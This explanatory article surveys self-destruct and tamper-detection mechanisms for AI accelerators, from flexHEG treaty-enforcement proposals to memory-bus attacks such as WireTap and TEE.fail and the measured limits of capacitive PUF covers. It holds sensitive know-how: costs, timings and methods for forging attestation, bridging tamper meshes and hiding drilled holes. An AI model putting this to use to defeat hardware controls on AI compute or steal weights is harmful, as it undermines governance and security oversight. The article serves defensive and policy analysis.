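# Self-destruct mechanisms that protect AI accelerators from physical tampering

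## What physical tampering is and how hardware can respond to it

A self-destruct mechanism for an AI accelerator uses sensors and circuits to detect a physical break-in and permanently disable the chip before the intruder extracts anything useful. An accelerator is a chip package built for AI computation, such as a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), together with its attached memory. The idea comes from the hardened devices that banks and armed forces use to store cryptographic keys. Since 2024, researchers have proposed it for AI chips, both to stop thieves from copying the models that run on them and to stop owners from removing usage limits built into the hardware. As of late 2026, the mechanism has been proposed and tested in laboratories, but no accelerator on sale appears to have one.

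### The parts that matter

An accelerator does its arithmetic on one or more compute dies, which are thin pieces of silicon. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies in the same package and hold a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, while the accelerator works with them. Each of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to *Secure AI*, a product page from the server maker Supermicro. The package sits on a circuit board, and fast links connect it to other hardware. NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between GPUs, carries 1.8 terabytes per second on these GPUs and joins 72 of them in a single rack. A separate network interface controller connects the GPUs to the rest of the data centre.

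An accelerator has a cooler on top to remove its heat. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) puts the heat from one NVIDIA B200 at up to 1,200 watts. Any protective shell around an accelerator has to let that heat out and the data links through.

The accelerator also holds a few secret cryptographic keys in protected hardware memory. These form part of its root of trust, the small core that every other security check depends on. The chip uses these keys to sign statements about what software it has loaded, and outsiders can verify the signatures. A related check, Secure Boot, lets the chip run only firmware (its lowest-level code) that the manufacturer has signed.

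Physical tampering means reaching an accelerator's parts with tools instead of through software. In one common attack, an intruder replaces the firmware and then disturbs the supply voltage just as the chip checks the new firmware's signature. On a chip without protection against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the intruder's firmware runs.

### Resistance, evidence, detection and response

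Tamper resistance makes an intrusion hard, and tamper evidence makes it visible afterwards. Tamper detection uses sensors to register the intrusion as it happens, and tamper response is what the device then does automatically.

One part can serve more than one of these purposes. Entrust's *Physical Security* describes a small hardware security module (HSM), a hardened device that stores and uses cryptographic keys. Epoxy covers its core to resist tools. The epoxy would also show damage, but inspecting it requires breaking the seal on the outer case, so the seal has to provide the evidence of tampering. Both the epoxy and the seal are passive during an attack.

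The right response depends on what the intruder wants. If a thief opens a server to copy a proprietary model's weights, the hardware should respond with zeroization, the immediate erasure of keys and other secrets. This removes the weights from memory, along with the keys that would decrypt any stored copy, and leaves the accelerator working. Petrie and Aarne add that the owner must learn of the break-in, or a compromised accelerator could go back into service. They suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and that staff investigate whenever a signal stops.

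Suppose an accelerator has a built-in limit, such as one on the size of the training runs it can join, and its owner opens the case to remove that limit. The owner wants the computing power, and erasing the secret keys would still leave an unrestricted accelerator. The hardware therefore has to disable the accelerator permanently before the owner can disable the limit. Self-destruct means this permanent disabling, whether the damage is electrical or physical.

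A designer could try to get the same effect from erasure alone by encrypting firmware the chip needs to run and wiping the key when an alarm goes off. Petrie and Aarne think this may not be enough against a sophisticated attacker. An attacker who obtained the firmware once could use it to revive every device, and a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

### From codebooks to bank hardware

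The practice of destroying secrets to prevent their capture is centuries old. Ross Anderson's *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*, begins with naval codebooks, which were weighted so that they would sink when a crew about to lose its ship threw them overboard. Russian one-time pads were printed on sheets of cellulose nitrate that burned furiously, and one American wartime cipher machine came with thermite charges. These methods required someone to have time to act, but enemies often captured key material in surprise attacks, so designers tried to make the destruction automatic. On some mechanical cipher machines, opening the case erased the key settings, and early electronic devices followed the same principle.

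The civilian branch began in the 1970s, when Mikhail Atalla had the idea of a black box to manage bank PINs. The HSMs that grew out of it were small computers in strong metal cases with a special memory for keys. At first, the power supply for that memory ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid erased the keys. This zeroization happened routinely when maintenance crews changed the batteries. It did not damage the hardware, and the bank's staff loaded the keys again afterwards.

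Lid switches did not stop anyone who cut through the casing, and a dishonest maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Manufacturers began encasing the core in solid epoxy, then adopted the tamper mesh, a dense pattern of fine conductors whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills through them. The IBM 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had such a mesh and was the first product to reach the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for these devices. Anderson and his students spent much of 2000 to 2005 attacking it. He writes in *Tamper Resistance* that they never found a way to defeat the hardware, though they found flaws in the banking software's command set that made the module leak PINs and keys.

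That record is the main reason to think tamper response can work at all, but it comes from devices that erase data rather than destroy hardware, and that run far cooler than a GPU. Most precedents for destruction are military. Some military equipment keeps its memory chips in steel cans, each with a thermite charge sized to destroy the chip without letting gas escape.

### The flexHEG proposal

In August 2024, a short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, proposed building compliance with international AI rules into the chips themselves. It required that nobody be able to bypass the on-chip check, even by highly sophisticated tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. It also required that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

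*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report from the same month, turned this into a design. Each accelerator shares a secure enclosure, which is sealed and monitored, with its memory and a second, much simpler processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through the second processor, which can read, encrypt or block it.

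The rules are stored in that processor's firmware. One rule could cap the total computation used to train a model. Each processor would count the operations behind an intermediate result and send the count along with the result to the next accelerator. A processor would block the next step if the running total was about to exceed the cap. Changing the rules would require signatures from a set number of authorized parties, so that no single government could impose new ones.

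In this design, the processor blocks forbidden computations without triggering the self-destruct mechanism, so the accelerator remains usable for permitted work. The self-destruct mechanism protects the processor and the enclosure, because an owner who could cut the processor out of the circuit could use the accelerator without restrictions. An attempt to breach the enclosure therefore wipes the secrets on both chips and disables the accelerator, for example by blowing a large number of microscopic fuses.

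The April 2025 technical report commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) explains more clearly when self-destruct is necessary. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, meaning proof of what an accelerator has already done. A country that has promised not to train models above some size, and that admits inspectors, could perhaps open a few enclosures unnoticed, but probably not a large fraction of those in a data centre. Discovery would expose the violation, and that threat deters attackers who must avoid being noticed.

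Seals do not stop attackers who don't mind being detected. A government that leaves the agreement can immediately break every seal in the building and run whatever it likes on the accelerators. A promise about future use is therefore credible only if removing the control also makes the accelerator unusable. This is the whole argument for self-destruct over seals, and it applies only where someone needs such a promise. Elsewhere, seals have a practical advantage because they probably need neither a battery nor a destruct mechanism, and designers could borrow methods from the monitoring of nuclear materials.

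The strength of the argument depends on the enclosure. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether state attackers could defeat the best existing enclosures, but in 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that they likely can. An enclosure might still be useful if opening each one cost so much that opening thousands was not worthwhile, but Petrie and Aarne describe that cost as difficult to estimate and give no figure.

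The schedule was also optimistic. The technical report aimed for deployment at scale by 2027, but it roughly estimates that hardware built into the accelerator would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work until the new chips displace the old ones at the frontier of AI development. A manufacturer that had started in April 2025 would reach that point around the beginning of 2029 at the earliest, which is why the report gives so much attention to parts that could be retrofitted.

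### What exists in late 2026

The memo expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. Public work since the memo consists mostly of separate pieces. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk, reported tests that physically destroyed NVIDIA P100 GPUs, an older data-centre model, but left integration with advanced tamper detection to future work.

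Others are working on the enclosure. TamperSec, a start-up, develops secure enclosures for AI hardware to prevent the theft of model weights and the disabling of on-chip controls, according to a job notice that jonathan h posted on the forum LessWrong. The company was then recruiting engineers to design and prototype tamper-detection parts, which suggests that the product was unfinished. PL Network's directory lists a project on open, tamper-proof GPU hardware that has demonstrated prototypes and raised philanthropic seed funding. In April 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, a paper on verifying what AI clusters compute, still listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions.

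Some commercial hardware responds to tampering. Private Machines sells the ENFORCER SRX1, which is a general-purpose server rather than an AI accelerator. HashiCorp, whose software runs on the SRX1, says the server detects and responds to physical tampering and is certified at the highest FIPS 140-2 level.

The closest product from a large chipmaker is AMD's Versal TR series, which AMD announced in November 2026. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which reproduces the press release, describes a second die full of sensors, bonded over the entire back of the main one. The second die detects physical attacks, and the device does not boot if someone tampers with that die or removes it, but AMD does not mention any destruction.

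AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips are not data-centre GPUs. Sugue (2026), in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*, lists the intended customers as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. The fastest version performs 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of Petrie and Aarne's figure for NVIDIA's H100. AMD expects samples in the second half of 2027 and production in the first half of 2028. For an older family of programmable chips, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026) advises customers who face a high risk of physical attack to consider adding their own tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

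NVIDIA's main protection against spying on a working accelerator is confidential computing, which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines as a set of technologies that protect data in storage, in transit and in use. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the system that keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only for computation. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the protection covers model weights, training data and users' prompts on the company's Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin platforms. Customers can check the machine remotely through attestation, a signed report on the hardware's identity and security state.

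The encryption covers more of the machine in some products and modes than in others. In Protected PCIe mode, traffic between GPUs crosses NVLink unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, confirmed that a physical attack could compromise this traffic, but noted that equipment to read NVLink may be hard to get. VentureBeat reported that the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. That should make tapping the links much less useful to an attacker.

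Encrypted links neither raise an alarm nor stop someone from opening the chip. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that NVIDIA did not claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Later that year, Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* reported on research that found major weaknesses in trusted execution environments, a technology that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all sell. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's version, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

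Better encryption would help protect weights from theft, but it would not enforce a usage limit on the accelerator's owner. This is because a trusted execution environment can verify the software that runs inside it but cannot stop the owner from running other software on the same accelerator.

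## The attackers and the physical attacks to be stopped

How strong an enclosure has to be depends on who wants to open it and how many accelerators they need. Petrie and Aarne describe four situations that differ in both respects. In some, the attacker is covert and fails if anyone notices the tampering, whereas an overt attacker doesn't care about being noticed.

| Situation | Attacker | Covert or overt | Accelerators to open |
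|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer evading its government's rules | Covert | As many as inspectors would miss |
| Treaty verification | A state hiding a violation | Covert | As many as inspectors would miss |
| Treaty enforcement | A state breaking or leaving a treaty | Either | Thousands, perhaps millions |
| Protection of model weights | An outside thief or a rogue employee | Either | Perhaps only one |

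Under domestic oversight, the developer either runs the accelerators in its own data centre or rents them from a cloud provider. Its main weakness is that any employee who knows about an attack might report it, so it can involve only a few trusted staff. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which Petrie and Aarne call one of the larger known deceptions of this type, involved dozens of people. If inspectors check accelerators at random, the developer can also tamper with only as many as it could plausibly report as lost. Buying information about a firmware flaw may suit it better than opening chips, because it could deny having used the flaw deliberately.

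A state that secretly violates a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to an attack, and its intelligence services routinely do such secret work. It may also have helped design or manufacture the protected accelerators. If so, it could have steered the enclosure's design towards a hidden weakness, such as vulnerability to one kind of laser attack. Petrie and Aarne think such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. Inspections and foreign intelligence still limit how many accelerators the state can open.

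Those limits no longer apply once a state openly breaks the treaty. It could then assign thousands of experts to find a flaw and turn the first successful attack into a repeatable procedure. How many accelerators it could compromise depends on how often the method works, how much equipment the state has, and how much time and money each accelerator takes.

A thief who wants model weights may need to compromise only one device. The thief might target a data centre that serves the model to customers, or might be an employee at a training site. Discovering the theft afterwards doesn't bring the weights back, so a tamper-evident seal protects them only to the extent that fear of discovery deters the thief.

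A tamper response must be more reliable to prevent the theft of weights than to enforce a treaty. Suppose attackers get past an enclosure once in a hundred attempts, and each failure destroys the accelerator. This enclosure would enforce a treaty well, because a state violating the treaty would lose 99% of the accelerators it opened. It would protect weights poorly against a thief who can keep trying, because the thief needs only one success.

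### Attacks that leave the accelerator closed

Some attacks on protected hardware don't involve touching the enclosure. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan server processors. The attack used only software, so no tamper sensor would react to it. The processor uses this secret to derive the key that signs its attestation reports, so anyone who has the secret can forge the reports.

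Chips also emit faint radio signals that can reveal the data they process. The IBM 4758 bank module had aluminium shielding and a filtered power supply to contain these signals. According to *Tamper Resistance*, IBM put the shielding inside the tamper mesh so that an attacker couldn't cut a slot in the shielding to use as an antenna.

Much of the recent published work concerns the memory bus, the wiring between a server's CPU and its main memory. The memory comes in plug-in modules, and an attacker who opens the server can insert a small circuit, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. Lee, Jung and colleagues used the unencrypted addresses on the bus to work out which parts of memory a protected program was using (*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, 2020). *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites a price of about $170,000 for such a setup.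 Companies that relied on trusted execution environments often argued that physical attacks needed expensive equipment and a controlled laboratory.

Three attacks that university teams published in September and October 2025 undercut that argument. All three exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so someone watching the bus can recognise repeated values without knowing the key. Intel's earlier design for consumer processors varied the encryption on every write, but Intel dropped this in the server version to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

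Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, makes two addresses point to the same place in memory. The team used it to read and write data inside SGX, one of Intel's trusted execution environments. The attack uses an interposer that costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. It also defeats the firmware defences that followed BadRAM, the team's 2024 attack, according to TU Graz's talk announcement, *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

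WireTap, an attack developed at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses a logic analyser to record signals without altering them. The team matched encrypted values against a dictionary of known ones and recovered an SGX attestation key. With that key, an attacker can pass off an unprotected computer as genuine SGX hardware. The Hacker News (2025) gives the cost as about $1,000, including the logic analyser, and SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* notes that second-hand parts are enough. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives the attack time as under 45 minutes.

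Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail, also from Georgia Tech and Purdue, extended the listening method to the newer DDR5. The attack cost under $1,000, and Chuang and colleagues write that hobbyists could build the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. Accounts of the time needed range from three minutes, in a report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), to about 15 minutes, in the Ritual review. The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, which a server's owner already has but a visiting thief would have to gain by compromising the software.

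TEE.fail extracted a key from an Intel machine whose security status was up to date. That key vouches for the machine's other attestation keys, so an attacker who has it can sign reports for software that runs with no protection. TEE.fail also recovered signing keys from inside an encrypted virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, despite a feature that AMD had added to prevent earlier attacks on its encrypted memory.

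The stolen Intel key also undermined NVIDIA's confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that a customer checks a protected GPU in an Intel server by verifying one report from the CPU and another from the GPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after these checks succeed. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU's report and presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own. Their jobs then ran without protection and still passed the NVIDIA check. A company that relied on this check before releasing its model weights could have sent them to an attacker's unprotected machine.

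This attack didn't require opening a GPU or reading its HBM, so an enclosure around the accelerator alone wouldn't have detected it. Either the enclosure must also contain the CPU and its memory, or the accelerator must protect its data without the CPU's help. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, note that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't trust the CPU, as a promising approach.

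Forged reports also matter for treaty verification. If inspectors accept a signature from any genuine machine, a state that opens one machine can use that machine's key to forge reports for many others. If inspectors instead check each signature against a list of machines, the state needs a key from every machine it wants to lie about.

Intel and AMD treat all three attacks as out of scope. In response to the first two, Intel (2025) repeated its 2021 statement that its memory encryption offers limited confidentiality against physical attackers and no protection against altered or replayed data. It declined to list either attack in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. In a second statement, Intel (2025) wrote that TEE.fail didn't change this position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), a bulletin on TEE.fail, also rules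 out mitigations.

This position makes sense for a customer who rents from a well-guarded cloud, because the operator keeps intruders out of the building and the encryption protects against malicious software. But many customers use the technology because they don't want to trust the operator, and under domestic oversight or a treaty, the operator is the suspect.

Software updates can't fix the flaw. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in current CPUs. The Battering RAM team confirmed that no software or firmware update would stop its attack, SecurityWeek reported. Some newer Xeon processors have an integrity mode that adds protection against Battering RAM's manipulation of memory addresses, but Intel doesn't claim that this mode prevents eavesdropping on memory traffic.

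Sakurai concluded in *TEE Anchor* (September 2026) that waiting for a robust hardware fix wasn't realistic. Several newer defences instead try to prove who holds a machine. With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, an owner signs a certificate for each machine it controls, and a customer can check that an attestation report came from one of those machines. Sakurai's system does the same across Intel, AMD and Arm processors and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check on Intel machines.

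Both methods assume that the owner is honest and guards its building, so neither helps when the owner is the attacker. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, according to the Ritual review, but an insider would need only brief access. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the owner's machines.

### Attacks on the chip itself

Other attacks require access to the accelerator itself. Fault attacks briefly disturb a chip so that it makes a mistake the attacker can use, such as accepting unsigned firmware. Attackers can cause faults through the supply voltage, the clock signal, a magnetic pulse or laser light. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found in *FATCAT* that a setup costing under $1,000 causes faults on a small NVIDIA board for robots and similar devices once the heatsink or enclosure is off. The result may not carry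 over to data-centre GPUs.

A magnetic pulse or a laser has to reach the chip at close range, so the attacker would probably have to open a protected accelerator's enclosure first. They may be able to tamper with the supply voltage without opening it, because power comes in from outside. Petrie and Aarne include detectors for voltage glitches and lasers among the sensors that could stop more sophisticated attacks. They also want the processor that checks the rules to resist faults caused by such attacks on its own.

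Probing means reading signals from a chip while it runs. An attacker can touch the wiring with fine needles, or point a laser at the silicon and measure how the reflected light changes. Encrypting the memory doesn't prevent this, because the chip has to decrypt data to compute with it. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues call the compute cores an attractive target.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from a device's random manufacturing variations, so the device doesn't have to store the key. But Petrie and Aarne warn that the key material still passes through wires and registers each time the device uses it, and an attacker could read it there. They suggest placing those wires where an attacker can't reach them without first destroying the PUF.

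*Tamper Resistance* describes attacks that show the skill required. Attackers used a knife, a logic analyser and patience to defeat bank modules that relied on solid epoxy. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used chemicals to expose the battery-powered chip of a security token while its circuits were live, even though wires embedded in epoxy protected it. Anderson thinks decent laboratory technique is enough for this attack.

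The most invasive attacks change the chip itself. A focused ion beam machine can cut and reconnect the wiring on a die. In principle, an attacker could use such tools to alter the circuit that enforces a rule, for instance by resetting the counter that tracks how much computation the accelerator has done. Petrie and Aarne expect that tampering with a rule-checking processor on the accelerator's die would require such advanced equipment.

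Petrie and Aarne give no prices for probing or ion-beam equipment, but attackers can rent it. In 1991, IBM divided attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. Anderson considers this division dated, because clever outsiders now rent the kind of equipment that funded organisations use, and university teams also attack at that level. Renting may be enough for a thief who needs one chip, but a state that needs thousands of altered chips has to repeat the work on each one.

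To probe or edit the chip, the attacker has to get through the enclosure without triggering the alarm, or defeat the alarm first, for example by cutting its power or freezing the memory. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the chip in a small enclosure inside a larger one. The outer enclosure would make it harder to position the tools.

### What certified hardware has withstood

The most demanding established benchmark for such enclosures is Level 4 of FIPS 140-3, the current version of the US standard. A Level 4 module must detect penetration from any direction and immediately erase its unprotected keys. It must also protect itself when the temperature or voltage leaves the normal range. Anderson describes a huge gap between Levels 3 and 4, noting that under earlier versions of the standard, experts could often attack Level 3 devices easily. Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 products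 in April 2025, all from IBM and Private Machines.

Nobody had publicly broken any of the four at that time. This is weaker evidence of their security than it sounds, because neither company publishes much about its tamper defences, which makes independent testing harder, and a state that had defeated them would have little reason to announce it.

Most published attacks on high-end modules exploited software flaws rather than defeating the physical protections. The flaws in the 4758's command set came largely from older devices with which the module had to stay compatible, and most rival modules were worse. Researchers found code in Chrysalis-ITS's Luna CA3 module that let them authorise the export of live keys without authentication. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune exploited a memory error in a Gemalto module to load firmware that could download all the module's secrets.

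In at least one module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90% of the key bits reappeared when the memory powered up.

An accelerator gives software attackers many more openings than a bank module, which answers only a limited set of commands. The accelerator runs programs that its users send it and depends on a large stack of drivers and other software. Even a perfect enclosure would not block attacks through those programs or that software.

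The SL5 standard (Thiergart et al., 2026) aims to protect AI models from operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is still a first draft and comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI labs and security specialists. Its control SR-9 requires tamper protection for accelerators that handle the most sensitive models. The protection has to cover every place where confidential data exists unencrypted, not just the root of trust. The standard lets each organisation choose the mechanism and mentions zeroization as a possible response.

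A related control, SR-9(1), extends the protection to design and manufacturing, because a backdoor added at the factory would bypass all the other protections. The draft also requires shielded racks to contain radio emissions. AI labs would have to negotiate the chip-level features before a chipmaker finishes its design. This is a lot to ask of a chipmaker, since Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

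For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts on what AI security needs most. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof "secure weight module" ranked eighth. The module would store a model's weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant boundary. It would accept only a minimal set of requests, mainly to run the model. Because it would have no operating system or drivers, it would have far fewer of the openings that let attackers defeat bank modules.

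Gekker and colleagues write that the designers of FIPS 140-3 didn't explicitly have state attackers in mind, so the module's specifications must go further. They want active intrusion detection, zeroization, a hardened enclosure, and defences against attacks that analyse power use or electromagnetic signals. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to 4 years. The complete module is probably several years from production. Putting what is effectively a full GPU in a tamper-resistant enclosure is much harder than protecting the simpler chips in a bank module. Even a finished module wouldn't stop a thief from training an imitation on the model's answers.

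FIPS Level 4, SR-9 and the proposed module all focus on protecting secrets, and the strongest response any of them specifies is zeroization. None requires an accelerator to disable itself permanently, which treaty enforcement would require.

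## Detecting an intrusion

An alarm triggers both zeroization and self-destruct, so neither can be more reliable than the sensors behind it. Most tamper sensors compare new readings with a reference reading that the manufacturer took when the device was intact. The device keeps measuring itself and raises an alarm when a reading differs from the reference by more than a set threshold. Harmless causes such as electrical noise, heat and vibration also change the readings and can set off false alarms if the threshold is low, but a high threshold misses small intrusions. A false alarm destroys the whole accelerator if it is built to self-destruct, whereas a bank module only loses keys that staff can load again.

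### Meshes on battery power

The IBM 4765, which succeeded the 4758, is wrapped in a flexible plastic sheet printed with a tamper mesh and protected by hard resin. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2018) describes how the mesh's tracks wind back and forth over four layers without visible gaps, at most 0.3 mm apart on the finest layer. A battery-powered circuit continuously measures the tracks' resistance. The reading changes if a drill cuts a track, which interrupts the current, or if a tool connects two tracks, which gives the current a shorter path.

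HP's Atalla module has a simpler mesh, a single loop with tracks 1 mm wide and 1 mm apart. The mesh is inside two covers that press tightly against the circuit board. Prying the covers apart releases the pressure, which opens several contacts and triggers the alarm.

*Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) describes several ways to defeat a tamper-detecting mesh. An attacker can push a probe finer than the gaps through the mesh, slip a needle between the lid and the circuit board, or disable the monitoring circuit. An attacker can also bridge the tracks around a small area with wire and then cut that area out. Bridging a 5 mm square in a mesh 100 mm square changes the total resistance by only about 0.25%. Warming copper by one degree Celsius changes its resistance by more than that, so a fixed threshold tight enough to detect the bridge would also trigger an alarm whenever a copper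 mesh warmed slightly, unless the circuit corrected for temperature very precisely.

In *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures*, Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue that battery-powered monitoring reacts instantly but cannot measure very sensitively. Precise measurement takes power, and a battery supplies little of it.

Some meshes measure capacitance instead, which is how much charge two conductors hold at a given voltage. With a resistive mesh, an attacker can measure a track while the device is off and substitute a matching resistor. Capacitances between fine tracks are tiny and depend on the surrounding layers and objects, so Immler and colleagues expect them to be much harder to match. A capacitive mesh can also detect damage near a track even if the track is intact.

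### Covers that generate a key

A capacitive mesh can also serve as a physical unclonable function (PUF). The cover that Immler and colleagues built needs no battery, because the device stores no usable key while the power is off. It rebuilds the key from the cover each time it starts, and damage to the cover changes the key.

The prototype is a flexible circuit board 140 mm square and about a quarter of a millimetre thick. It has 16 transmitting electrodes on one layer and 16 receiving electrodes on another, with a copper shield on each side. The electrodes are winding copper tracks 0.1 mm wide with 0.1 mm gaps. Each transmitter crosses each receiver about 1,800 times, giving each of the 256 pairs a total capacitance of roughly 50 picofarads. Small irregularities in the copper make each total differ slightly and unpredictably from the design value.

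The circuit isolates these irregularities by driving two neighbouring transmitters with opposite signals, so that the capacitance they have in common cancels out and only the difference reaches the receiver. This yields 128 values per cover. Across 115 covers, the values had a standard deviation of 29.6 femtofarads (fF, thousandths of a picofarad), while the noise in a single reading had a standard deviation of 1.7 fF. The variation that makes up the key is about 17 times as large as the noise.

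The device sorts each value into one of 40 equal intervals and derives the key from the interval numbers. At the factory, it encrypts its secrets with this key and then discards the key. It keeps only correction data, including an offset that moves each value to the middle of its interval.

The team then drilled holes in several covers. It first had to turn off a continuity check, which would have raised the alarm as soon as a drill cut a track. The cover is designed to detect holes of 0.3 mm or more, which always cut at least one electrode on each layer. A 0.2 mm hole always cuts at least one electrode on one of the layers, but a 0.1 mm hole may cut none. One 0.3 mm hole in the centre of an electrode pushed 47 of the 128 values out of their intervals. A similar hole near the beginning of an electrode changed all but one of the values.

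Repairs made the damage harder to detect. After the team drilled a 5 mm hole and reconnected the tracks with fine copper wire, 18 values were still wrong. This test favoured the attacker, because the team had exposed the chip underneath in advance and repaired the inner electrodes before mounting the cover. When they repaired a 0.3 mm hole, only 8 values were wrong. An attacker who somehow learned the other 120 would have to guess the equivalent of about 28 bits, which a computer can do quickly. A separate measurement of total capacitances, rather than differences, still clearly revealed both intrusions.

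Holes much smaller than 0.3 mm remain a weakness. Immler and colleagues considered laser drilling impractical because lasers tend to cut cone-shaped holes that are wide at the top. Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022) write in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* that lasers can generally make holes as narrow as tens of micrometres, and they rely on other obstacles to keep such holes from being useful, such as a casing too thick for the short tip of a probing needle to reach through.

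### A threshold in numbers

According to the published figures for this cover, the circuit measures capacitance in points of 0.0132 fF, and each interval is about 500 points wide. The correction data centres every value in its interval, so a value has to move about 250 points in either direction to leave it. The noise in a single reading has a standard deviation of 130 points, so the threshold is 250 / 130 = 1.9 standard deviations from the centre. Averaging ten readings cuts the noise to 39 points, which makes the distance 250 / 39 = 6.4 standard deviations.

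Heat uses up part of this margin. Immler and colleagues tested three covers between −20 °C and +60 °C and found that, after correction, a representative group of values drifted by less than 130 points. A value that has drifted by 130 points has only 120 points left, or 3.1 standard deviations with averaging. If the noise follows a normal distribution, these distances give the following rates for an intact cover:

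| Reading | Distance to threshold | Chance that one value leaves its interval | Expected number out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1.9 standard deviations | 5.5% | 7 |
| Average of ten | 6.4 standard deviations | About 1 in 7 billion | 0.00000002 |
| Average of ten, all values drifted by 130 points | 3.1 standard deviations | 0.1% | 0.13 |

A single reading is too noisy to be useful. On an intact cover, it would put about 7 values in the wrong interval, nearly as many as the 8 that changed after a hole was made and repaired. The interval is 3.9 standard deviations of the noise wide, so it extends about 1.9 on each side and contains only about 95% of single readings. Garb and colleagues give the figure as 99.99% because they use the full width.

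Averaging nearly eliminates false alarms from noise. At 0.384 seconds per averaged reading, a cover that measured itself continuously would produce about one stray value every eight months. That is rare for one device but not for a large fleet, so a single stray value should probably not trigger self-destruction.

The chance of a missed alarm depends on how far the values move. Immler and colleagues calculate that an unrepaired 0.3 mm hole shifts at least 23 values by 500 points or more. This puts each value at least 250 points beyond the threshold, which is again 6.4 standard deviations with averaging, so noise would almost never hide even one of these shifts, let alone all 23. A carefully repaired hole is harder to detect. Immler and colleagues found that temperature typically put fewer than three to five values in the wrong interval, so a rule that tolerates those errors and still catches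 the repaired hole must set its limit somewhere between 5 and 8 such values.

Even this narrow gap may not exist in a hot enclosure. Garb and colleagues analysed temperature data from the same project and found that values moved by up to 1,500 points between 20 °C and 60 °C, with most changes within 700 points. A drift of 700 points is nearly three times the threshold. The earlier figure of 130 came from a single pair of transmitters, which may explain why it was lower. The designer could widen the intervals, but the cover would then tolerate more damage and yield a shorter key.

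The device needs error correction to rebuild the key despite noise and heat, but error correction can also repair the errors that a drill causes. Immler and colleagues expect an attacker to work at the temperature of the original factory measurement, because heat then uses up none of the error correction that can hide the damage.

Garb and colleagues propose a code from the theory of eavesdropping, which lets the intended receiver decode a message but prevents a listener with a noisier connection from doing so. They treat the intact cover as the good connection and the drilled cover as the noisy one. In simulations, an attacker still had to guess the equivalent of 100 bits of a 306-bit secret.

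### Why PUF covers still need active sensing

A PUF cover protects its key without power, so the device does not need active sensing while it is off. It does need active sensing once it has started, because the key and the data it unlocks are then in ordinary memory, and drilling through the cover does not erase them. Without active sensing, the device would detect the damage only the next time it measured the cover.

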